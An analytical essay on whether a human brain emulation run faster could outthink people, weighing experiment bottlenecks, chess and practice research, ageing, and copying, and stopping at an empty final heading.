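*Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, argues that researchers could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run more of them at once and choose them better. It describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Such machines help most when researchers have many quick tests to run, and do little when a single test is slow, because a thousand five-year trials run side by side still take five years.

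A stronger reply is that a faster mind could choose its experiments better. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. There is no evidence for that ratio, and it concerns intelligence rather than speed. But at a speed-up of 1,000, a mind would have 19 subjective years during a week-long experiment to analyse the last result and design the next test. If that planning made three quarters of the experiments unnecessary, a project that is half waiting at normal speed would finish about 8 times faster, instead of about 2. Planning probably saves much more in some fields than in others, and is likely to save least where results most often surprise researchers.

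Some discoveries may need no new experiments because the evidence is already available. *Think Twice* argues that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes came much later. These cases suggest that people can overlook a discovery for a very long time. However, they are chosen with hindsight, so they give little idea of how many such discoveries are waiting now. Anyone who thought of a balloon or a microscope would also still have had to build and test it.

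*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons arrived within six years. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, though it calls this figure subjective. It attributes the increase to money, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration, only some of which one fast mind would supply.

The remaining way to avoid an experiment is to simulate it. Kelly anticipated this and objected that somebody has to test a simulated cell against real cells, which limit how fast the testing can go. *Think Twice* concedes that models need physical tests, but replies that once part of a model has passed them, nobody has to repeat them. Engineers can design a large bridge from known laws without first discovering how steel behaves. The reply works well for bridges but much less well for human cells, because researchers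 are still trying to build a reliable model of them.

Simulations also take computing time, which thinking faster doesn't shorten. Fugaku needed 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse cortex activity. To a mind running at 1,000 times life speed, that wait would feel like nearly nine hours. The mind's owners could buy more computers, but the simulations would then compete for hardware with the emulation itself.

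Waiting may also take up a larger share of research time as a field matures. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, someone who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first prize-winning work involved making a piece, attaching a few wires and measuring it at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking graphene and boron nitride in a precise sandwich, wiring it, and then destroying the layer beneath while keeping every surface clean. This is one person's experience of one field, but if it is typical, a fast mind would gain most in the early years of an experimental science, before the easy experiments had been done.

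### Slow senses and sped-up surroundings

The biologist PZ Myers (2012), in *and everyone gets a robot pony*, objected to the second step of the argument, that hardware can speed up a brain without changing anything else. Brains depend on timing. Some neurons respond to small differences in when their inputs arrive, some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes, and axons differ in how they carry signals. Myers asked how anyone could speed up a brain without disrupting these processes.

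In a digital emulation, the timing is part of the model. If one spike arrives two milliseconds after another, the program computes two milliseconds of brain activity between them, whether that takes the computer two seconds or two microseconds. A commenter, Marcus Ranum, compared the emulation to a simulated car engine, which would have to fail at 10,000 revolutions a minute if the simulation were accurate. But running the program faster doesn't raise the engine's simulated speed. An engine turning 3,000 times a minute still turns 3,000 times in each simulated minute, and the computer gets through more simulated minutes in the same real time.

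Myers's worry does apply to analogue chips such as BrainScaleS-2, whose circuits can't pause for a late message.

Myers then changed his argument, writing in the comments that without a vastly sped-up model of the whole universe, the result would be a brain "running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank". The better-known form of this objection is that a fast brain fed by slow senses would break down. Myers never put it quite that way, but Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced artificial intelligence, took him to be assuming that the emulation would receive its input in real time.

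Speech and film played at normal speed would certainly be useless to a mind running 1,000 times faster. A word that takes one second to say would seem to last almost 17 minutes, so the mind could not hear it as speech, and a film would show a new frame every 42 seconds.

Shulman replied that the brain can receive its input from a simulated world instead of the ordinary one. If the emulated person has a simulated body in a virtual room, the computer can speed up the brain, body and room by the same factor. It then runs the same programs and gets the same results sooner. To the emulated person, a dropped cup would seem to fall at the usual speed. Shulman conceded that the emulation couldn't interact with slower people in real time, but it could exchange text, audio and video files with them and play the recordings at a speed that suited it.

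This answers the objection about slow senses, provided someone can build good enough surroundings. Another commenter, Andrew G., thought this would be easy compared with emulating the brain, since everyday mechanics would be realistic enough unless the builders included a physics laboratory. That seems plausible for surroundings like a desk and a garden, but a commenter called Cuttlefish pointed out that a person's surroundings also include other people, with brains of their own. Only other emulated minds running at the same speed could keep up as human company, and each would need roughly as much hardware as the first.

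According to *Superintelligence 5*'s summary of his book, Bostrom also suggests that a fast mind could partly cope with a slow world by having a very small body. Small limbs can move back and forth faster than large ones, so a tiny robot might handle tiny objects at closer to the mind's own pace. That could speed up the manual steps of an experiment, but not the growth of a cell culture.

A virtual room contains only what its builders put into it, so someone using a virtual laboratory would learn only the physics they had programmed. New facts would have to come from outside, and at a speed-up of 1,000 they would seem to come very slowly. A colleague outside who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take nearly three hours, and an email answered the next day would arrive after 2.7 subjective years. Less than nine hours would pass outside in each subjective year, so an emulated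 scientist would soon be far ahead of everyone else's work and unable to learn much from it.

The emulation could slow down to hold a conversation, then speed up again. An hour's meeting would take no more outside time for it than for any other participant, but it would give up 1,000 hours of possible work. A person might also be unable to bear the long stretches between conversations, and exchanging files might do little to help.

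### What a fast human mind could transform

A fast mind would make the biggest difference in fields where the work is almost entirely thought and the worker can check the result without leaving the desk. Pure mathematics is the clearest case, followed by theoretical computer science. Philosophy and fiction also involve little waiting, though readers would still need ordinary time to judge the work. A fast historian could work through whatever archives other people had already scanned.

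Speed would help most where each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a group can match a faster individual only on tasks it can divide, and then loses time to communication. A thousand mathematicians usually can't finish a thousand-day proof in a day, because most of them would have to wait for someone to work out the earlier steps. One mathematician sped up 1,000 times could, if they could find the proof at all. A group does bring more varied knowledge and approaches. The guide suggests that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times, but an emulation of one person would return to the problem each time with the same education and habits.

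Software, engineering design and theoretical physics would gain less evenly. Much of the work is thought, often based on known laws or existing data, but eventually somebody has to run the program, build the machine or test the prediction. Speedups of ten or a hundred times seem possible on projects that need few such tests. In experimental chemistry and materials science, the gain would depend on how much robots could shorten each test and how many tests careful planning could remove.

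Speed would help least in clinical medicine, ecology and the study of ageing, because the slowest step in these fields is waiting for living things to change. A fast mind might take only an afternoon to find a treatment that everyone had overlooked in existing data, but doctors would need years to find out whether it worked.

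## Can more thinking time make up for limited ability?

A faster mind would work out sooner anything the original person could have worked out eventually. It is much less clear that speed would help with problems the person could never have solved. The best-known example in this dispute is the sped-up dog in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

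The argument behind the question goes roughly like this:

1. Some problems need a particular ability, such as forming a certain kind of concept, and extra time can't replace it.
2. A dog lacks the ability that algebra needs, so a faster or longer-lived dog would still learn no algebra.
3. Humans may stand to some problems as dogs stand to algebra.
4. Running an emulated human faster gives it no new abilities.
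5. There may therefore be problems that an emulated human could not solve at any speed.

Few people would dispute what Vinge implies about the dog, but step 3 is the weak point because it rests on an analogy. A dog can't state an algebra problem, while humans can state many problems they haven't solved. If some problems are beyond us the way algebra is beyond dogs, we probably can't state those either, so nobody can give an example.

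Bostrom also uses the gap between animals and humans to explain quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he adds a comparison between people who have a certain mental capability and people who lack it. For example, some people with good eyesight and memory can't recognise faces, and looking for longer doesn't give them the ability. But many of them learn to identify friends by voice, hair or clothes, so people who lack an ability can sometimes do the task another way.

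### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects step 3. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the passage.

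A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense. If Rees meant that our brains are too slow or store too little, computers can make up for that, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees meant a limit that no such aid could remove, Deutsch thinks he was claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

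Deutsch extended the argument to specialised brain parts in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. If mathematical insight depends on a region that some people lack, a device could do that region's job by computing the same electrical and chemical signals that the region exchanges with the rest of the brain.

Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog, because he thinks animals run very sophisticated inherited programs but don't create explanations. A faster dog would just run the same program faster. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. He and Vinge disagree about whether any ability is as far beyond humans as creating explanations is beyond dogs.

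Computational universality doesn't settle whether more thinking time can make up for limited ability. It shows what is possible with unlimited time and storage, and Deutsch concedes that we couldn't solve some problems within the age of the universe. For example, an emulated person could try to work through a cleverer mind's program by hand. Even a simple spiking model needs about 10^18 operations for one second of brain activity. At ten seconds an operation, reproducing that second would take about 300 billion years, or 300,000 years of outside time if the emulation ran a million times faster than a biological brain.

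Someone could also be able to run any program without knowing which one to run, or follow a program correctly without understanding the result. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gave the example of a small child who can learn every symbol and rule of Boolean logic (the algebra of true and false) without knowing what it is for. If the child forgot a rule, they couldn't work it out again.

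Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, as another commenter pointed out, so his claim about explanation needs its own support. The comparison with the supernatural is not enough. Something could have an explanation that another mind could grasp and humans could not. Deutsch would call that possibility arbitrary because we have no evidence of it, but we might have no evidence even if it were true, because humans can't notice that they have missed an explanation they can't think of.

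Deutsch also allows humans to keep adding hardware, and he says they could match any other mind because they could increase their speed and memory to the same level. An emulation that has only been sped up has no extra memory, so it might still fall short even if he is right about humans with unlimited aids.

Patel asked why, if every human is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults in a national survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed this to people's knowledge, culture and interests, which he calls software. He gave the example of a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests inborn differences. Deutsch thought some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the correlation.

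Patel had the better evidence, since Deutsch could not say what that feature was. But Deutsch's own explanation would also limit an emulated mind. The emulation would start with one person's knowledge and interests, and even in a thousand subjective years it would not learn a subject it didn't care about.

### Holding several things in mind

Running an emulated mind 1,000 times faster would speed up its thinking but wouldn't enlarge its working memory, which holds the things a person is thinking about at a given moment. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that working memory holds about four items. An item can be a familiar group, so a chess master may hold a whole formation of pieces as one item, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

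Notes ease this limit whenever a person can divide the work into small steps. Nobody can keep all the figures of a long multiplication in mind, but anyone who writes down each partial result can multiply numbers of any length. Readers can check a very long proof the same way, by comparing each line with the few earlier lines it depends on.

Notes help less when a discovery requires seeing that several facts fit together, because the person doesn't yet know which facts to look up. Suppose the answer depends on a relation among four of 1,000 notes. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 13,000 subjective years. A millionfold speed-up would cut that to less than five outside days. If the relation involved six notes, the search would take more than 400 outside years even at that speed. Someone who can hold only four items in mind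 at once might also look at the right six and miss the connection.

Researchers don't choose notes at random, so these figures are a worst case. A diagram or a new concept can also combine several items into one, but somebody has to think of it first.

### When each choice doubles the work

The number of combinations also limits how much speed helps with many problems unrelated to memory. Suppose a solution consists of n yes-or-no choices, and a set of choices can be checked only once it is complete. There are 2^n possible sets. A mind that runs s times faster can test s times as many sets in the same outside time, which allows for log₂(s) more choices. A million-fold speed-up allows for only about 20 more, since log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9. The table assumes that testing one set takes one subjective second.

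| Yes-or-no choices | Time at human speed | Outside time at a speed-up of 1,000 | Outside time at a speed-up of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 years | 9 hours | 34 seconds |
| 45 | 1.1 million years | 1,100 years | 1.1 years |
| 65 | 1.2 trillion years | 1.2 billion years | 1.2 million years |

Speed helps even less in the example Deutsch conceded, the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Someone checking every route at one per second could solve it for 12 cities in a year, while someone a million times faster could solve it for only 17.

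However, mathematicians have found methods that rule out most routes without checking them, and have solved some cases with tens of thousands of cities. One good idea can therefore help far more than a million-fold speed-up. We can't work out from the arithmetic how often extra time produces such ideas, so we need evidence from people.

### Chess at different speeds

Chess provides the best measurements, because tournaments limit thinking time precisely and computer programs evaluate moves better than any human. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a bright beginner is around 1000, a good club player 1600, a master 2200 and a world champion 2800.

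The computer scientist Kenneth Regan rates the quality of players' moves on the same scale by comparing them with the programs' choices. A standard game gives each player about 150 minutes for 60 moves. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), Regan reports that quality falls by 240 points in rapid games, which allow about 25 minutes, and by 575 points in blitz, which allows about five. If these averages hold at every level, a grandmaster rated 2700 plays blitz about as well as a 2125 player plays in a standard game, with thirty times as long. Within this range, extra time makes up for a large difference in ability.

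But each doubling of thinking time seems to help less than the one before. Going from five minutes to 25 adds about 144 rating points per doubling, and going from 25 to 150 adds about 93. If every further doubling added 93 points, a chess champion with 1,000 times the standard time would gain roughly 930. If the gain per doubling kept shrinking at the same rate, the total gain would never exceed about 400. A 2800 player would therefore reach about 3730 in the first case and 3200 in the second. Regan lists the program Stockfish 16 between them, at 3544. With only two intervals measured, we can't say which estimate is closer to the truth.

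Individuals also vary. Regan's earlier post *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) estimated that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played at a 2945 rating level in the rapid games that decided his 2018 title match, better than he played in the slow games. The estimate could be off by 190 points either way because it covers few moves. Regan also accepted a reader's point that a struggling opponent can make the winner's moves look better than they are.

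Comparing the same players in slow and blitz games gives firmer evidence. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) studied 20 grandmasters who played both kinds of tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999. They matched 104 pairs of games between the same opponents and used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. The average loss per move was 0.20 of a pawn when players had about three minutes a move and 0.38 when they had 7.5 seconds. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse with less time.

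Vidulich and Tsang also review a laboratory study in which players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. Strong and weaker players both chose better moves than they first mentioned. In difficult positions, they kept their first move only about a quarter of the time.

More time does little to change how chess players rank against each other, though. Vidulich and Tsang cite an earlier study in which players' blitz rankings accounted for 64 to 81% of the variation in their rankings in slower chess. Most of the difference between strong and weak players is therefore already present when they have almost no time to calculate.

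Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance that it was the best one, even after they adjusted for several measures of difficulty. This is probably because players think longest about positions they find hard, and the measures miss some of that difficulty. Players with more time left on the clock, though, tended to choose slightly better moves.

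The difficulty of a decision can affect the error rate more than the time available does. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examined online chess games in which each player had three minutes in total. A small increase in how easy it was to blunder in a position changed the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available. But even the large increases were only seconds or minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a mind with years to spend.

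Correspondence chess players can consider a move for days or weeks, but The Spectator notes that they may also use computers freely. Their results therefore no longer show what human thought alone can do with that much time.

### Reasoning tests and insight

Raven's matrices, a widely used reasoning test, show people a grid of abstract patterns with one piece missing and ask them to choose the piece that fits. The designers intended the test to be untimed. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) compared three levels of time pressure and found that pressure lowered accuracy by 0.35 of a standard deviation, which would be about five points on an IQ scale.

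At least some of the five-point loss came from feeling rushed, rather than from having fewer minutes. Even people whose time limit let them finish at a leisurely pace hurried from the first question. They also used poorer strategies, and their accuracy fell even when Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long. An emulated mind with a subjective century before its deadline might avoid that part of the loss, unless it worried about the deadline anyway.

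People's scores still differ when the test has no time limit. If everyone eventually solved every problem, the untimed test couldn't measure ability. Gonthier reports that timed and untimed scores correlate very well, and that a few volunteers in his laboratory worked for over an hour trying to finish the test. Able people tend to slow down much more on hard problems than less able people do, so they may benefit most from extra time.

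Insight problems bear more directly on Vinge's question, because people often fail them by making a mistaken assumption. In the nine-dot puzzle, the task is to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people never think of drawing past the edge of the square, and no arrangement of lines inside it works. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every few seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before people found the answer. People who can't tell whether they are getting closer to a solution have no way to judge whether another year of effort would be worthwhile.

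All these experiments lasted minutes or hours. They show that extra time improves human thinking, though the gains probably shrink as more time is added, but they can't show what would happen if someone spent ten years on one problem. In ten years, a person would also learn new methods and concepts, and that expertise might matter more than the extra time to think.

### Editing or enlarging the brain

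If an emulated mind reached a limit, its owners could try to change the brain itself. Chalmers argues that making the emulation more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent, because once it behaves like the original, further accuracy only brings it closer to the same person. But he thinks people might modify emulated brains to increase their intelligence, or use them to learn how intelligence works and then build something better.

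*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's case for this route, which is that software is much easier to alter than tissue. Engineers could edit a copy and keep the original. They could add components without fitting them inside a skull, and build dedicated systems for subjects that humans handle with slow general reasoning. We recognise objects at a glance because much of the brain specialises in vision, but we have no comparable system for reading computer code. Sotala describes a proposed "codic cortex" that would immediately recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing.

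Sotala suggests that extra computing power might also act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. That makes it plausible that enlarging an emulated brain would make it more intelligent, but each of those larger brains grew and learned as a whole. Nobody knows how to connect a billion new neurons to an adult brain so that they improve its thinking and leave its memories intact.

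Builders who had copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know which changes to make. Sotala cites an argument that it may be impossible to calculate how a whole mind will behave from the rules its parts obey. In that case, the builders would have to use trial and error. They could make thousands of copies, change each one differently and keep the best. At a speed-up of 1,000, a harmful effect that took 20 subjective years to appear would show up in about a week. But if the copies are conscious, this method would mean experimenting on thousands of people and deleting most of them.

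Chalmers also considers whether human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that no small change to a mind like ours would make it more intelligent. He thinks this is unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Even if it is, an unedited emulation might design a different kind of mind to solve the problems it couldn't solve itself. Programmers have already done something similar by writing chess programs that play far better than they do. Bostrom calls what a mind can achieve this way its indirect reach. He thinks that fast minds and qualitatively better minds have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the other.

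In each of these cases, the solution would come from more than a faster or older human. If an emulation with a doubled cortex solved a problem that the original person had failed to solve, we still wouldn't know whether the original could have solved it with another thousand years.

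## What would centuries of study add?

Even if nobody edits it, an emulated mind might improve a great deal by studying for longer than anyone has lived. At a speed-up of 1,000, it could complete a thousand years of study in one calendar year. At ordinary speed, someone would have to keep the computer running for the full thousand years.

The fast mind would spend its thousand years with roughly the same books and papers it started with, while the slow one would see new instruments, data and theories arrive. The slow mind would also wait no longer for an experiment than any other scientist, and it could talk to people. But in its first forty years it would achieve about as much as a person does in a career, and much of what it learned early would go out of date. A physician who mastered the medicine of 1500 and was still practising today would have had to discard nearly all of it.

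A long life also does little to help anyone keep up with new work. Researchers publish roughly three million scientific papers a year. Someone who read one an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to read a single year's output. An immortal reader would fall further behind every year, while a mind running at 1,500 times human speed could read every paper as it came out.

Nobody has studied a subject for centuries, so the evidence on what that would add comes from people who have practised for weeks, years or at most a few decades.

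### The power law of practice

People who repeat a task get faster, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice:

T = a × P^(−b) + c

Here T is the time the task takes on attempt number P, while a and b depend on the learner and the task. The last term, c, is the time that practice cannot remove. Bagayoko (2010) illustrates the law with a problem-solving task in which the first attempt took 991 units of time and the second took 397. The 19th attempt took 99 and the 20th took 97, so by then another attempt saved only about 2%.

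Suppose a task takes 100 minutes the first time, b is 0.5, and the learner does the task 1,000 times a year. The table shows how long the task would take later.

| Length of practice | Time if c is zero | Time if c is 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 190 seconds | 210 seconds |
| 10 years | 60 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 50 years | 27 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1,000 years | 6 seconds | 26 seconds |

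If c, the shortest time the task can take, is zero, the first year of practice makes the learner about 32 times faster, and the next 999 years make them 32 times faster again. If c is 20 seconds, someone with a thousand years of practice is less than twice as fast as someone with fifty. The two predicted times differ by only a tenth after a year, but by a factor of more than four after a thousand. But c can't be zero, because then the task would eventually take no time.

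The best-known evidence that improvement continues for a very long time comes from a 1959 study by the psychologist Ted Crossman. *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019) describes his data on ten women operating cigar-making machines. Even workers who had made more than ten million cigars seemed to be getting very slightly faster. But Crossman was comparing workers with different amounts of experience, so part of the trend could have come from slow workers leaving the job.

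Later researchers found that an exponential curve, which levels off at a fixed final time, fits individual learners better than the power law does, while the power law better fits averages across many learners. Crossman thought learners try methods more or less at random and keep any that are faster, so improvements become rarer as the current method gets better. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated such a search, and both curves fitted the results almost perfectly, so Crossman's explanation doesn't settle which curve is right. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, proposed instead that learners combine familiar steps into larger units, and that progress slows because large units are useful in fewer situations.

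Both curves describe speed at a fixed task, which is a small part of scholarship. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who practises a slow movement for years isn't trying to finish it sooner. The power law does fit the time Isaac Asimov took to write his books, but that time doesn't measure how good they were.

Individual learners don't follow smooth curves either. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt reanalysed classic studies of individual performers and found plateaus with little improvement, dips while people tried new methods, and leaps when a new method worked. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student who, after more than 200 hours of training, could repeat 79 random digits instead of the usual seven. He was a keen runner and remembered some groups of digits as running times. When the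 experimenters gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

A mind that studied for centuries might make many such leaps, or it might make little progress for most of that time. We can't extrapolate from decades to centuries because the next leap depends on an idea the learner hasn't had yet.

### How much practice explains

In 1993, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists how much they had practised. By the age of 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson's team concluded that differences in practice could largely explain differences in performance. If so, an emulated mind might improve greatly by practising 1,000 hours a year for a thousand years, about a hundred times the best violinists' total.

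Macnamara et al. (2014) tested the claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. They counted any structured activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues report that, after later corrections, deliberate practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sport, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

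The figure for professions matters most because research is a profession, but it has the weakest support. It rests on seven results from 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara et al. also found that practice explained much more of the variation in performance in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in the air. Since nobody can rehearse a discovery, research is probably closer to the unpredictable end.

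Ericsson rejected these figures. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Kyle Harwell argued that the definition was too broad. They kept only 14 of the 88 studies, and practice then accounted for 61% of the variation after they corrected for unreliable measurements. Hambrick and colleagues replied that the correction assumed people's reports of their practice were less reliable than Ericsson had said elsewhere. With the more usual assumption, the share drops to about 46%. In another reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson pointed out that two of his critics had co-authored an analysis in which practice-related factors accounted for more than half of the variation in peak chess ratings.

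But even if researchers agreed on the percentage, it wouldn't measure how much one person gains from more practice. Suppose ten students start with different scores, practise for the same number of hours, and all double their scores. Practice produced all of their improvement, but because they all practised equally, it explains none of the differences between them.

Hambrick and colleagues report that players at a chess club in Buenos Aires who became masters needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to do so. At 1,000 hours a year, that is three to 24 years. An emulation of a slow learner could therefore reach levels that the original person wouldn't have had time to reach. But these players all became masters within a normal lifetime, so their results can't show whether there are levels beyond those people already reach.

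More of the same practice may not be what people need to reach the highest levels. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less, and other sports more, than athletes just below them. Nobel laureates in the sciences had made slower early progress than winners of national awards, and had more experience of other disciplines and occupations. Among 911 operas by famous composers, success rose with the number of works the composer had already written in all genres, but fell with the number of earlier operas in the same genre.

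Selection may explain part of this pattern. People who reach the top with less practice probably had some other advantage, so practice can look harmful within an elite group even if it helped everyone in it. Still, the findings give some reason to think an emulated scholar would gain more from studying many subjects over a few centuries than from studying only one.

### Age and achievement

Most people do their best work before the end of their careers, which suggests that learning doesn't simply accumulate. *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?*, a forum essay on skill plateaus, cites research in which famous composers were almost twice as likely to have written their best piece in their 30s as in their 50s. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that eminent creators' output usually climbs steeply, peaks about 20 years into a career and then declines slowly. The peak comes earlier in pure mathematics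 and poetry than in history or philosophy.

Simonton also found that when people peak depends more on how long they have worked in a field than on their age, so late starters peak late. That counts against bodily ageing as the main cause. He suggested that each person begins with a stock of potential ideas and gradually uses it up. If he is right, an emulation would inherit whatever was left, and even if it never aged, the stock wouldn't refill. But nobody has measured such a stock directly, and a person who moved to a new field might acquire a new one.

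Roberta Sinatra and colleagues examined the publication records of thousands of scientists in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists tend to have their big successes early because they publish more papers then. This suggests that a mind that kept up its output for centuries could keep having big successes, but decades of experience didn't improve the scientists' odds for each paper. If the same held for an emulation, its best work in a thousand years would surpass the best of a forty-year career mainly because it had made more attempts.

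In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. The average age at which they produced their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Later generations began producing important ideas at an older age, largely because they spent longer in training, and they didn't make up for the delay by achieving more in later life.

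An emulation could avoid some causes of late-career decline. Mental speed and working memory start to fall in early adulthood, and older people lose brain cells and develop diseases such as Alzheimer's. An emulation would reproduce these changes only if its builders included cell ageing, although an emulation of a 70-year-old would start with the losses that person already had. Vocabulary and general knowledge usually keep growing into the sixties, so they might continue to grow in a brain that stayed healthy.

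Other causes have more to do with careers. Senior scientists often spend their time on committees and raising money, and some have less reason to work hard once they have a secure job. The owners of an emulation could spare it those duties, but they might not be able to keep it from settling into fixed habits of thought, and this problem could get worse over centuries.

These causes are often hard to tell apart. The same forum essay cites a study in which 20 more years of a doctor's experience was associated with about one extra death per hundred elderly patients. In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues found a similar gap in death rates between patients of younger and older hospital doctors in the United States, but not among doctors who treated many patients. Ageing alone doesn't explain why the gap was absent among those busier doctors. Older doctors with few patients may be out of practice,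 or may still be using what they learned in training.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones explains the later start by what he calls the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. They can train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists then need teams to solve broad problems. Jones found signs of all three in American patent records. The average age at a first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, inventors became less likely to change fields, and the average team grew by about 17% a decade.

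One mind that had mastered many fields wouldn't have to find the right colleague, or explain a problem to someone who used different terms. It might also notice connections that no specialist knew enough to see. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and read elsewhere that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually thick blood. Researchers in the two areas hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. However, he had no medical training and made the connection by searching the literature, so a good search can find some of these connections without centuries of study.

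A long life would give an emulation time to learn many fields, but not necessarily to stay current in them. Suppose it takes ten years of full-time study to master a field and 100 hours a year to keep up with it afterwards. An emulated scholar at ordinary speed, working 2,000 hours a year and forgetting nothing, would master its tenth field after about 134 years. By then, keeping up would take half its time. It would master its twentieth after about 720 years, and from then on would have no time to learn or discover anything else. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would have two million working hours in each outside year, and keeping up with a field would still take 100 of them, so the limit would be 20,000 fields. These inputs are guesses, but whatever the true figures are, the limit rises with the emulation's speed and not with its lifespan.

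A scholar who needed no colleagues would also lose their criticism. Sotala notes that people may tend to invent good reasons for what they already feel, and that organisations use peer review to counter such biases, though groups can also talk themselves into mistakes. Isaac Newton wrote around a million words about alchemy, which did little for chemistry. He wrote them mostly in private, so nobody was in a position to tell him he was wasting his time. An emulated mind could publish its work and invite objections, but if it knew 20 fields and its critics knew one each, they might not be able to follow the arguments that most needed checking.

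### Copies that study different subjects

Copying seems faster than having one emulated person study 20 fields in turn. The person could become 20 copies, each studying a different field. All of them could finish in ten years, and each would have only one field to keep up with.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes other uses for copies. Owners could save an emulated worker when rested and at its best, then run fresh copies from that moment for short tasks and delete them afterwards. Hanson likewise expects short-lived copies to do much of the work in an economy of emulations. Owners could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best to start the next generation. This might reveal much better ways for one particular person to learn. But each new generation would keep only what the chosen copies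 had learned, and anything else the deleted copies had learned would be lost.

To get one mind that knew all 20 fields, someone would have to merge what the copies had learned, and no one knows how. Each memory depends on changes to many synapses, which can each take part in many other memories. Studying chemistry might strengthen a synapse that studying law had weakened in another copy. Averaging the two changes could damage both memories, and a builder who didn't understand how the brain stores knowledge couldn't tell which change to keep.

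Sotala mentions a proposal that minds could share skills as modules, if skills turned out to be self-contained, so that only one copy would have to learn each skill. Another proposal is that minds might join their brains and exchange thoughts directly. Neither has been possible even with animals, and a subject like chemistry is unlikely to be a self-contained module, because chemists also use their general knowledge of language, numbers and physical objects.

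Until somebody solves that problem, the copies would have to teach each other by talking and writing. Sotala suggests that they would misunderstand each other less than strangers do, because they attach similar meanings to words. But a copy that had studied law would still need years to become a chemist. Twenty specialised copies would therefore be a team, with much of the burden of knowledge that a single learned mind was supposed to remove.

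The copies would also have the same blind spots, so ten different people would usually be more useful for checking work than ten copies. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing an error, the chance that they all miss it is about one in a thousand. If ten copies would all miss it because of an assumption the original person never questioned, the chance is still 50%. Studying different subjects would make the copies less alike over time, but they would all have started with one person's childhood, education and tastes.

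### A very learned human, or something more?

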